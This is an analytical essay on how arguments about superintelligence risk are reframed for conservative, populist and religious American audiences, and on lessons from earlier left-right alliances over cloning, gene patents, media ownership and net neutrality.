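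Toscano's objection could help a treaty more than Bannon's hostility to China does. Suppose winning the race is worth nothing to Americans, because it would bring a society they don't want, but losing it is still worth −10. With a 10% chance of losing control, the United States would need to be only about 31% sure that China had stopped, instead of 90%, and much weaker inspections would be enough. Bannon's view of China has the opposite effect, because the worse a Chinese victory would be, the more certain Americans must be that China has stopped.

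## How the risk argument changes when it is retold

A China hawk and a safety advocate can support the same chip controls for different reasons, so a speaker looking for allies has some choice about which reasons to give. If the choice changes only the emphasis of the safety argument, a listener who later hears the rest of it will still want the same law, but if it changes the content, a different law would satisfy the listener.

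### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative who has long been active in effective altruism, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many of the administration's staff. He posted the text on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Miller thought that safety advocates, who mostly lean left, were neglecting potential allies in the party that controlled the government.

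Miller kept much of the safety argument. He told the audience that the companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody understands the networks they train. He said that reading one network's connection strengths aloud would take about 130,000 years. He put the chance of extinction at well over 50% and called for a global shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced through regulation and treaties, which is similar to what MIRI wants.

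Only the first of the five parts of Miller's talk was about extinction. He said many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it, so he spent the other four on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He predicted permanent unemployment for everyone, with husbands no longer breadwinners and every child "a ward of the state". He also said young people who got used to an artificial partner would find no human good enough.

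These four parts change the cause of harm. In the safety argument, superintelligence is dangerous because nobody can control it, whereas in most of Miller's talk it causes harm by working as the companies intend. Anyone persuaded by this would, like Joe Allen, oppose even a superintelligence that engineers had made perfectly safe.

The education argument could lead to a much weaker law. Miller asked whether AI tutors would teach children family values and Christianity or "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". A company could meet that objection by selling a conservative tutor while continuing to train larger models. One LessWrong commenter similarly suspected that much of the hostility at the conference would disappear if an AI took the conservatives' side, and noted that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was already an attempt at this.

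Miller also changed who was to blame. He hardly mentioned competition between companies, and instead described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" who had replaced religion with a cult of superintelligence, which they call the "sand-god" because silicon chips come from sand. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and wanted "digital borders against invasion by alien intelligences". Allen used the phrase "algorithmic immigrants" a year later.

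The talk also overstated how much experts agree. According to Miller, almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence would be Russian roulette, and they disagree only about whether one of the revolver's six chambers is loaded or five. That implies a risk of at least 17%, but in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. Miller also claimed that the more people know about AI, the more they expect doom. After a reader challenged this, he narrowed it to people who know more about AI risk.

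Overstating the certainty of disaster can make treaty inspections seem unnecessary. Miller compared the race with China to two drivers heading for the same cliff, and said neither country would be tempted to break a ban once both realised that building superintelligence was suicide. If disaster were certain, he would be right, and a treaty would need no inspections. But under the illustrative numbers used earlier for the two-country race, a government that puts the risk at 50% would stop only if it were more than 10% sure that its rival had stopped. A politician who believed Miller's comparison might sign a treaty without inspections, which a rival less sure of disaster would break.

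### The call for stigma and the reaction to it

Besides supporting laws, Miller asked the audience to call superintelligence "Evil" and to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He had argued for something similar before the conference in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, where he ruled out violence because it almost always harms the cause it is meant to serve.

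The writer Kaj Sotala said on LessWrong that he had expected to welcome an appeal to conservative values but found the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong that did much of the early work on AI risk, among the people with a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who knew most about the problem.

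Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". He called much technical safety work "safety-washing" that helps companies look responsible while they continue. When another reader asked why he had brought up Rationalists, Miller said he considered himself one in many ways and had claimed only that the groups overlapped. He added that many Rationalists had gone to work for AI companies.

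Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted stigmatizing people responsible for building superintelligence but not everyone "associated with" it, a phrase that could include people trying to make it safe. Miller largely agreed, so their views were closer than the talk suggested. But the conference audience had heard only the broader version, and a law based on that version might punish engineers whom inspectors would need.

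Sotala also warned that attacking AI as a liberal project could lead liberals to defend it. Miller answered that speakers should choose arguments for each audience, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and economic inequality for liberals. However, these arguments support opposite policies if machines take most jobs. Miller told conservatives that a guaranteed income would turn "every mother" into "a welfare queen", while someone worried about inequality would probably want that income. Both groups could support a ban on superintelligence, but they would become opponents if the ban failed.

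The other side can use stigma too. Miller later complained in *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes* that Trump, David Sacks and the Department of War had launched a campaign to portray effective altruism as "treasonous and toxic". He had called AI developers traitors, and the administration was now making much the same charge against the movement that funds AI safety. Conservatives who have learned to look for traitors could believe either side, and most already trust Trump.

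### Other speeches at the conference

Miller lists talks by Josh Hawley on unemployment, Mike Benz on censorship and Rachel Bovard on transhumanism. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted conservatives to learn from labour unions, which have long confronted new technology. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, defended the AI industry and compared its founders to America's founders. Miller took the microphone and told him that the industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

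Steve Bannon's closing speech is a good example of a populist retelling. He granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but called it a bottomless pit, with a downside "that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". This warning is vaguer than the safety argument but compatible with it. He then questioned the loyalty of Silicon Valley's engineers and their right to decide for Americans.

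This objection is about who decides, so Congress could satisfy it by giving elected officials control of the companies, even if those officials then ordered the companies to build superintelligence faster. Bannon has since asked that powerful models require government approval, which is much closer to what safety advocates want, but that demand doesn't follow from anything he said about the engineers.

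### AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who warned in a sermon that "AI wants to be God", began it with the Book of Revelation, the New Testament's prophecy of the end times. He told Higgins that as more people predict doom, others conclude that "the Bible must be right".

Safety advocates warn of disaster to prevent it. Hutchinson's listeners see signs of disaster as confirming a prophecy, and they believe no act of Congress could stop what God has foretold. Some would still want AI companies restrained, since they also vote and have children to look after. But the prophecy itself gives them no reason to prefer one AI law to another.

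Other end-times readings have different political implications. Endtime Ministries' *The Race to Build a God?* opens with Mark Zuckerberg's warning about concentrating AI in a few powerful institutions and compares the race to Lucifer's rebellion against God. As policy, Zuckerberg's warning favours spreading AI more widely, which would make a halt harder to enforce. The same ministry's *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks* reports the mathematician John Lennox's fear of surveillance and totalitarian control. A reader who shares that fear might distrust any government strong enough to police AI training.

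During a series of technology outages in November 2026, CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026) featured Ben Peterson, a combat veteran who warned against relying too much on AI. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) raises the question of how Christians can capture the technology "for the glory of God". Doing so requires using AI, and perhaps using it more.

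Some Christians reject such readings. The New Testament scholar N.T. Wright considers speculation about AI and the Antichrist "very American", according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). He still thinks AI threatens human flourishing and urges Christians not to surrender the responsibility God gave them. His view leaves people in charge of what happens, so it fits a campaign for new laws much better than prophecy does.

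### The versions side by side

The table compares the three retellings with the safety argument. Hutchinson places AI in the end times, and some of the entries for that retelling are inferences from this.

| | Safety argument | Miller | Hutchinson | Bannon at the conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | AI that nobody can control | The same, plus AI that works as intended (content) | AI that wants God's place (content) | A danger nobody understands (emphasis) |
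| Culprit | Competition | Godless, left-wing developers (content) | AI itself (content) | Engineers of doubtful loyalty (content) |
| Certainty | Disputed, from low to above 90% | Extinction likely, ruin certain (content) | Foretold (content) | Unknown (emphasis) |
| Remedy | Supervision, a slowdown or a treaty | A global shutdown (emphasis) and stigma (content) | Faith more than law (content) | Let others decide (content) |
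| Success | No superintelligence until people can control it | No superintelligence ever (content) | People heed the Bible (content) | Americans are in charge (content) |

Changing who is blamed for the risk can change what would satisfy the audience. When populist broadcasters attack billionaires, for example, replacing the people in charge could be enough. This kind of change is the easiest to overlook because it seems to affect only the tone. Changing what counts as success matters most once a law exists. Miller's listeners and the safety advocates could vote for the same ban, then fight over it as soon as scientists announced that they could control the technology.

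That fight may be hard to avoid, because many opponents of AI already think in moral terms. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans. A majority of AI's opponents said they wouldn't change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers also analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found slightly more moralising about AI than about vaccines or genetically modified food. Miller's stigma would therefore build on an attitude many people already hold. These people would loyally support a ban but would be poor judges of whether a safety test had worked.

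### Experiments on reframing

Psychologists have studied a more careful way of adapting an argument to its audience, called moral reframing, which keeps the policy but changes the reason given for it. In principle, this changes only the emphasis. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it with messages about the environment. Most such messages appeal to preventing harm, a value liberals stress. When the messages described pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity, conservatives supported protecting the environment about as much as liberals did. Miller used moral reframing in the talk when defending a shutdown by appealing to marriage, but not when blaming atheists.

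Later research gives less reason to expect large gains from tailoring. In two experiments, Argyle and colleagues (2025) had AI write arguments against people's political views. The arguments changed minds, but those tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs did no better than generic ones.

The largest recent experiment on messages about AI covers AI's economic effects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or none. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one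 raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

The pessimistic statement also raised the share of people who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points, nearly twice its effect on support for intervention. People mostly repeated the reason they had been given. A speaker who warns conservatives about job losses should therefore expect them to ask for help with employment.

None of the statements made people more willing to act. About 45% of those who read nothing said they would sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on that share, while the balanced one reduced it by 3.5 points and the optimistic one by 3. Only about 3% of all participants signed. When the researchers contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The results didn't differ significantly by political ideology, which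 is some evidence against the need for a separate conservative message. But the statements were about jobs, and the experiment came before the AI hacks and warnings of 2026, which may have made people easier to mobilise.

In August 2026, research by the consultancy Engagious tested an argument closer to Miller's themes. It replaced a weak argument with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, though slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives. Advocates who use that argument only with churches may be misjudging both liberals and conservatives. Some conservative men worried that American regulation would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. This group, at least, seems open to the usual safety argument about competition.

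Reframing can also put off a speaker's own side. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes five online experiments on this reluctance. One of the researchers explained that sharing a message on social media also signals the sharer's values. Safety advocates, most of whom lean left, might agree with every demand in Miller's talk and still not want to share it.

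### Experiments on party cues

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a position. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that researchers expect voters to fit AI into existing disputes and adopt their leaders' views. If they do, the cue from Trump's word "hoax" may matter more to Republicans than anyone's choice of moral language.

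DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured how much such an attack can reduce a messenger's persuasiveness. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Those who first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less than a neutral comparison group. Human speakers may not lose as much influence, and even the chatbot lost only part of its own, so a safety advocate whom Sacks calls a partisan could probably still persuade some Republicans.

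A surprising messenger may instead reduce polarisation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that took a partisan position. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by siding with the other party but agreeing with the participant, or by siding with the participant's party but disagreeing with them. That supports the hope behind putting Bannon and Bernie Sanders on one stage, although people who are less polarised don't necessarily agree about AI.

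None of these experiments compares a religious or populist version of the safety argument with the original, or measures which law people would want after hearing each. Siyu Wang of Villanova University planned a related test for autumn 2026, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026). Wang would ask 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then to divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

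### Whether every audience needs its own reasons

Defenders of retelling can reply that every argument is framed in some way. MIRI chose to compare AI training with evolution, and Tegmark chose the phrase "suicide race". Putting extinction first is also a choice, and it suits people who are used to thinking about small chances of enormous losses. A Baptist who cares most about family is not making a mistake, and is as entitled to be given reasons as a reader of LessWrong.

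I think this reply works for changes of emphasis but less well for changes of content, because framings can still be true or false. Miller claimed that AI companies wanted users to form their closest relationships with chatbots. Sotala objected that most large AI companies, with the possible exception of Musk's, had shown no such wish, though he conceded in the discussion that followed that Meta might be another exception. A conservative who checked Miller's claim and found it exaggerated would have reason to doubt the part about extinction too.

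Telling each party a different story can also make compromise harder. *How new issues become polarized* notes that state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with strong support from both parties, but that opportunities for bipartisan action have since become rarer. The research behind it identifies competing definitions of the problem as one possible trigger of polarization. If conservatives are told that AI is a plot by atheists and liberals are told that it is a plot by billionaires, their representatives will be trying to solve different problems when they negotiate a bill.

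Sotala suggested that in the passage on marriage, Miller could have told the audience that chatbots were damaging relationships so badly that even liberals were worried, and that the two sides agreed on this issue. That version would still have appealed to a conservative value, but without presenting an enemy. It would probably have drawn less applause, but Miller could have delivered it to either party without changing the legal proposals.

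## Earlier alliances over cloning, gene patents, media ownership and the internet

Between 1995 and 2006, activists on the American left worked with religious conservatives or gun owners in four campaigns about technology and the media. The allies wanted roughly the same thing for different reasons, as safety advocates and populists do now. The earlier allies were most successful when they were trying to stop something.

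### The 1995 appeal against gene patents

Jeremy Rifkin, a writer who had long fought the biotechnology industry, planned the first of these campaigns with a task force of the United Methodist Church, according to the Roanoke Times (1995). On 18 May 1995 they presented the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting. About 185 religious leaders, including 91 Catholic bishops, had signed it, according to Friend's *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*. BioWorld reported that Rifkin asked the patent office to voluntarily stop granting such patents until Congress had examined the ethics.

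The best-known conservative was Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptists' policy arm. He said that gene patents usurped the ownership rights of God. Counterbalance quotes Rifkin as saying that they drained life of its "intrinsic nature and sacred value". The theologian Ted Peters argued that Rifkin considered nature itself sacred and wanted technology to leave it alone, a view that neither Judaism nor Christianity accepts. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998) used Peters's argument to warn religious leaders against Rifkin. Land, by contrast, welcomed many uses of genetics but objected to owning the results. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) suggested that the appeal attracted so many signatures partly because some of its statements were ambiguous.

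In June the Southern Baptist Convention, which then had 15.6 million members, called for an immediate moratorium on these patents. BioCentury's *Baptists start a call for patent moratorium* (1995) reported that about 95% of those at its annual meeting voted in favour. The biotechnology industry mostly kept quiet and waited. The alliance ended without a quarrel because hardly anyone did anything after signing. A year later, BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996) reported that neither the promised legislation nor the promised church campaign had appeared, and that Rifkin was starting again with feminists.

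Congress barred patents on human organisms in 2004, but the ban did not affect patents on genes. Medical associations, researchers and patients challenged gene patents in court, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring human genes could not be patented.

### The campaign to ban human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The same procedure with human cells would produce a cloned embryo. A doctor could then transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus (reproductive cloning), or a scientist could extract its stem cells, destroying it (research cloning).

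In a Gallup poll of May 2002, 90% of respondents opposed cloning meant to produce a child and 8% did not. Research cloning divided people more, with 61% against and 34% in favour, because scientists hoped stem cells would help treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's.

Abortion opponents led the campaign for a complete ban. Some feminists and environmentalists joined them, but they were worried about different things.

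| Group | Main objection | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| National Right to Life Committee | Research destroys human embryos | A permanent ban on creating cloned embryos |
| Judy Norsigian and other feminists | Collecting eggs endangers women and creates a market in eggs | A ban on cloned babies and a five-year pause in research cloning |
| Friends of the Earth and other environmentalists | Cloning could lead to genetically modified people | A ban on cloned babies and a pause in research cloning |
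| Rifkin | Companies would turn human life into a product | A permanent ban on both |

In *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, Weiss (2002) pointed out that the environmentalists' concern about genetic enhancement did not really require a ban on cloning, because the two are different technologies and Congress could have outlawed enhancement separately. Some activists thought the cloning debate was their best chance to change the course of the science.

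#### Why the House passed a ban

On 31 July 2001 the House of Representatives considered two bills on human cloning. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, wanted to ban all of it, with up to ten years in prison for offenders. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to ban only cloning meant to produce a baby. The House rejected Greenwood's version by 249 to 178 and then passed Weldon's by 265 to 162, according to Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001). Weldon's bill received 16 more votes than had been cast against Greenwood's, so some supporters of the narrower ban evidently preferred a complete ban to none.

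The left-wing allies made little difference to this result. 200 Republicans and 63 Democrats voted for the Weldon bill, and most of those Democrats came from conservative or blue-collar districts. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Federal Policies on Cloning* counts only 12 of the 63 as liberals. If all 12 had voted the other way, the bill would still have passed 253 to 174.

#### Why the Senate did not

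Republicans seeking a complete ban on human cloning needed support from the left much more in the Senate than in the House, because a Senate bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. When they tried to advance a complete ban in 1998, they got 42 votes, all from opponents of abortion. By June 2002 senators were about evenly divided between a complete ban, sponsored by the Republican Sam Brownback and the Democrat Mary Landrieu, and a ban only on cloning to produce babies, sponsored by Dianne Feinstein and others. About a dozen were undecided.

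Abortion opponents thought the ban that 90% of the public supported would make matters worse, so the Senate did not pass it. If scientists could create cloned embryos but nobody could implant them, the law would in effect require their destruction. The National Right to Life Committee called such a law "far worse than no legislation at all" and warned that it would hold a yes vote against any senator who cast one, according to NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002). The health secretary also said he would recommend a veto.

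Abortion opponents ranked a complete ban on human cloning first, no law second and a narrow ban last. The biotechnology industry and many patients' groups had the reverse ranking. Each side had enough senators to block the other, and both found having no law acceptable.

The feminists and environmentalists mostly feared cloned or modified people, so having no law was probably the worst result for them. They asked for a compromise that would ban cloned babies and pause research. Russo's *Cloning steps sideways* reported that in June Brownback considered a two-year moratorium on all cloning. BIO, the biotechnology industry's lobby, rejected the idea because Congress finds it hard to lift a ban after passing it.

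An earlier halt in federal funding supports BIO's point. In the 1970s the government said it would fund research on fertilising human eggs outside the body once an ethics board had reviewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) explains that officials dissolved the board in 1980 and never replaced it, so the temporary halt lasted until 1993. The Statement on Superintelligence carries a similar risk, since its ban would end when scientists agree and nobody is responsible for determining whether they do.

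In the end, the two sides disagreed over the order of the votes. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, wanted the Senate to vote on Brownback's bill first. Brownback refused because he feared that if it failed, its supporters would back the narrow ban to get some restriction, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. In the House, the order of the votes had helped his side.

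The House passed a complete ban for a second time in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again did not vote on it. In 2007 the House rejected a narrow ban by 213 to 204. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015) found that there was still no federal law, while seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only cloning to produce babies.

#### How the alliance came apart

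In January 2002 Rifkin published a statement in which more than 60 progressives supported a complete ban. He predicted in The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* that biotechnology would increasingly lead both groups to break with their usual political allies. The American Prospect then contacted some of the signers for *Sins of Petition*. The historian Howard Zinn regretted signing because, he said, "I didn't really know the issues". Michael Lerner, the editor of *Tikkun*, said he had endorsed more than he believed. A former president of the American Public Health Association had misread the statement and had since signed an opposing petition.

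Abortion opponents had meanwhile used the alliance to their advantage. The National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators, saying that environmental and women's health organisations supported Brownback's bill. The sociologist Herbert Gans then withdrew his name from a letter that asked only for a pause in research. He complained that abortion opponents had changed its political meaning by using it for their own purposes. The American Prospect supported research cloning and had an interest in finding people with regrets, but it named and quoted them.

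Many feminists had stayed away from the start. National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) reports that some were reluctant to join Norsigian because she was on the same side as the people trying to outlaw abortion.

Max Tegmark has used cloning as an example of a technology that people stigmatised so thoroughly that it never happened. That is a fair description of cloned babies, since nobody has credibly shown that one exists. The example is better evidence for the power of stigma than for that of alliances or laws, but stigma was not the only obstacle. The Scottish scientists put new nuclei into 277 eggs to get one lamb, so cloning a person would have been reckless, and the Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to forbid it. Research cloning, which many people defended and hoped to profit from, went ahead, and scientists in Oregon succeeded in 2013. Many people likewise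 defend superintelligence and hope to profit from it.

### The fight over media ownership

In June 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, voted 3–2 to relax its limits on media ownership. Television networks could now buy stations reaching 45% of the national audience, up from 35%. In the largest cities a single company could own a daily newspaper, three television stations and eight radio stations.

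The National Rifle Association (NRA) and MoveOn, a liberal campaign group, both objected. The NRA feared that a few networks hostile to guns would control what Americans heard. MoveOn and consumer groups worried about local news and about giving so much influence to a few owners. Neither had to accept the other's view of what was wrong with the media, because restoring the old rules would satisfy both.

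MoveOn and the NRA campaigned separately against the FCC's new media ownership rules. According to Free Press' *Bipartisan Senate Coalition Votes to Roll Back New FCC Media Ownership Rules*, MoveOn's campaign director named the NRA as an ally and said MoveOn's members had sent the Senate more than 200,000 comments in two days. On 16 September the Senate voted 55 to 40, with 12 Republicans in favour, for a resolution to cancel the rules. TV Technology's *Senate votes to wipe out FCC’s new media ownership rules* reports that the Senate had approved such a resolution only once before.

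The vote had no legal effect by itself. The House also had to agree, but its leaders were reluctant, and President Bush had threatened to veto attempts to undo the rules, according to PBS (2003). A federal appeals court had already suspended the rules just before they were due to take effect. In January 2004 Congress set the national limit at 39%, which let the owners of CBS and Fox keep all their stations, and that June the court sent most of the other rules back to the FCC. The allies had helped stop much of the change, but the court probably deserves more of the credit. After that, the allies had little reason to keep working together.

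### The net-neutrality campaign

MoveOn found new conservative partners in 2006, when Congress was rewriting telecommunications law. The SavetheInternet.com coalition wanted the law to require net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all content equally. Without it, a telephone or cable company could charge websites for faster delivery or slow down the ones that didn't pay. The coalition's members included the Christian Coalition, Gun Owners of America and the American Civil Liberties Union, as The Washington Times (2006) reported. Google, Amazon and eBay also lobbied for net neutrality.

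These allies had much more similar reasons than the opponents of cloning did. Each group relied on the internet to reach its supporters and did not want a cable company to decide how well its website worked. Free Press' *One Million Americans Urge Senate to Save the Internet* quotes MoveOn's co-founder as saying at a joint press conference that "everyone from MoveOn to the Christian Coalition should get in". The Christian Coalition's representative spoke of keeping the internet a free marketplace.

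The coalition still lost the votes. A House committee rejected a net-neutrality amendment by 34 to 22 in April, as Mark (2006) reported in *GOP Gets Its Way on Net Neutrality*. The full House rejected it in June by 269 to 152, with only 11 Republicans in favour, and passed the telecommunications bill without it. A Senate committee then split 11–11 on a similar amendment, so it failed. But the bill, which the coalition disliked, never reached a vote in the full Senate, partly because of the dispute over net neutrality.

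The Christian Coalition's support for net neutrality gave Republicans less political cover than its allies probably hoped. The National Taxpayers Union's *Coalition Members Urge the House of Representatives to Oppose "Net Neutrality"*, a letter from conservative groups, opened by attacking MoveOn's "extreme ideology" and called the proposal government regulation of the internet. Gun Owners of America later agreed that it was government regulation and left the pro-neutrality coalition in 2010. The FCC's Democrats adopted net-neutrality rules in 2010 and 2015, and its Republicans repealed them in 2017.

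### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a well-known model of such alliances in 1983. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* illustrates it with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they stood to make money when legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. The two groups never had to meet. In 1999 Yandle wrote that lasting social regulation "evolves when it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups", a line quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

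Yandle's model fits the net-neutrality campaign well, since Google and Amazon stood to save money while MoveOn and the Christian Coalition talked about free speech. It also fits the media-ownership fight, where Capitol Broadcasting Company's *Senate Votes To Repeal New Media Rules* (2003) lists the broadcaster among the opponents of the new rules. In the cloning debate, the model best fits the supporters of research, because biotechnology companies hoped to profit from it and patients' groups made the moral case for it. The campaigns against gene patents and cloning had no comparable business support, and both failed, as Yandle would have predicted.

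The "bootleggers and Baptists" model doesn't explain why the net-neutrality coalition lost in 2006 even though it had both commercial and moral supporters. The telephone and cable companies on the other side also had money at stake, and the model is little help when both sides have commercial backers.

A bigger problem is that the model has only one group of Baptists. Abortion opponents, feminists and environmentalists all had moral reasons for opposing cloning, but their reasons led to different laws. Bootleggers will usually accept any version of a law that makes them money, while people who think an act is gravely wrong may refuse a compromise that permits it, even if the alternative is no law at all.

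Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in 2023, describing sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. The model could fit Anthropic's donations to the Public First network if strict rules would burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself. An alliance between a safety researcher and a pastor doesn't fit, because both are Baptists in Yandle's sense and they may want different laws.

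### What the successful efforts had in common

The table separates the two things the net-neutrality coalition was trying to do.

| Campaign | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gene patents, 1995 | Get a new restriction | No legislation a year later |
| Cloning, 2001–2003 | Pass a new criminal law | Passed the House twice; no vote in the Senate |
| Media ownership, 2003 | Block new rules | Senate voted 55–40; Congress and a court undid much of the change |
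| Net neutrality, 2006 | Pass a new rule | Lost 269–152 in the House |
| Net neutrality, 2006 | Block a bill without that rule | The bill died in the Senate |

The two efforts that at least partly succeeded each aimed to block a single act, so the allies didn't have to agree on why they opposed it. The NRA and MoveOn never had to discuss what good journalism looks like, whereas the opponents of cloning had to decide what to do about research. The Senate's July 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits this pattern.

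Keeping separate organisations seems to matter less. It may limit embarrassment, but these cases give little reason to think that it wins votes. Separation let the NRA and MoveOn work on the same side without answering for each other. The opponents of cloning also kept their distance, and National Journal doubted that the left and right would stand near each other at a press conference, but abortion opponents still used the left's name in advertisements. The net-neutrality allies shared a coalition and a platform and did no worse.

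The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on two partial successes, in 2003 and 2006, plus the AI vote, and one of them owed much to a court. Any group finds it easier to block than to legislate, since most bills in Congress fail without an unusual alliance against them. People remember these four campaigns because the partners were unlikely. Nobody has counted the less memorable ones, and including them could easily change the pattern.

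## The case for and against seeking these allies

Past campaigns are a poor guide to whether safety advocates should seek allies on the right. Safety advocates have debated the question since Trump's re-election, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and in newsletters. Nearly everyone in the debate takes the dangers of AI seriously, so they disagree mainly about politics, and the events of 2026 have tested some of their predictions.

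### Republicans hold power

In November 2024, staff at AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), published an early case for courting conservatives. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, they argued that Trump might be president when companies build AI as capable as people, so someone had to persuade his party. Few people in the field were well placed to do this. In AE Studio's own survey, more than 98% of alignment researchers and effective altruists identified as something other than conservative.

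Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025) that a sudden change of tone would fool nobody. Republicans would see that organisations that had spent years asking for heavy regulation were now calling their projects "America First", and Democrats would remember the change. Leicht thought advocates would most likely fail to change Republican policy and still look too right-wing for Democrats to work with. He added that borrowed slogans can do harm. The Trump administration talked about winning the AI race when it scrapped limits on chip exports, and policy groups had helped make that language respectable.

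Leicht also thought Republicans might well lose the midterm elections, and they did. Safety advocates will now need both Democratic leaders and Trump to pass a law, so offending either party could hurt their chances.

Leicht allowed that advocates might be right to ignore the long-term damage to their relations with Democrats if AI soon improves itself so quickly that later policy hardly matters. He considered such rapid progress unlikely, but many of the people he was trying to persuade do not. Much of the disagreement about courting Republicans is therefore about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

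### An issue owned by one party

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that safety advocates should fight only the political battles they can't avoid, such as those over computing power, licences and treaties. It compares an advocate with other causes to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, so that people start to doubt the asteroid warning. The essay recommends that safety organisations be formally nonpartisan and cultivate champions in both parties, and that their public figures keep quiet about other causes.

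This is an argument for having Republican allies but against adopting their other causes. Humans First's October platform, which included both visa restrictions and export controls on chips, is a borderline case.

The essay argues that "a polarized issue is a stalled issue," and its main evidence is climate change, which became a left-wing cause in America despite its universal appeal. The record on climate is more mixed. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans cut many of its tax credits in the budget bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. One party can sometimes act alone, but the other can undo its work, which would be a serious problem for a treaty or a limit on training that has to last for decades.

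One reader replied that advocates should join the left, which already wanted to restrain AI, while the right mainly wanted to beat China. Another participant objected that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence weakens that objection.

A third reader suggested that AI safety would divide nationalists from internationalists. The dispute over China fits this prediction well, since Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed about the danger but wanted opposite policies towards it. If the reader is right, advocates will need nationalists who can accept a treaty as well as a champion in each party.

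### Conservatives' own reasons to care

AE Studio's staff argued that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what civilisation has built. They reported that Republican lawmakers often became alarmed once they understood how little engineers know about how their models work internally, and then began suggesting remedies themselves. They concluded that the field needed "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)".

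However, AE Studio's staff also told conservatives that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress". The remedy conservatives liked most was a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio does this kind of research, as its staff acknowledged. The meetings provide some evidence that Republicans would fund safety research, but little evidence about whether they would restrain AI companies.

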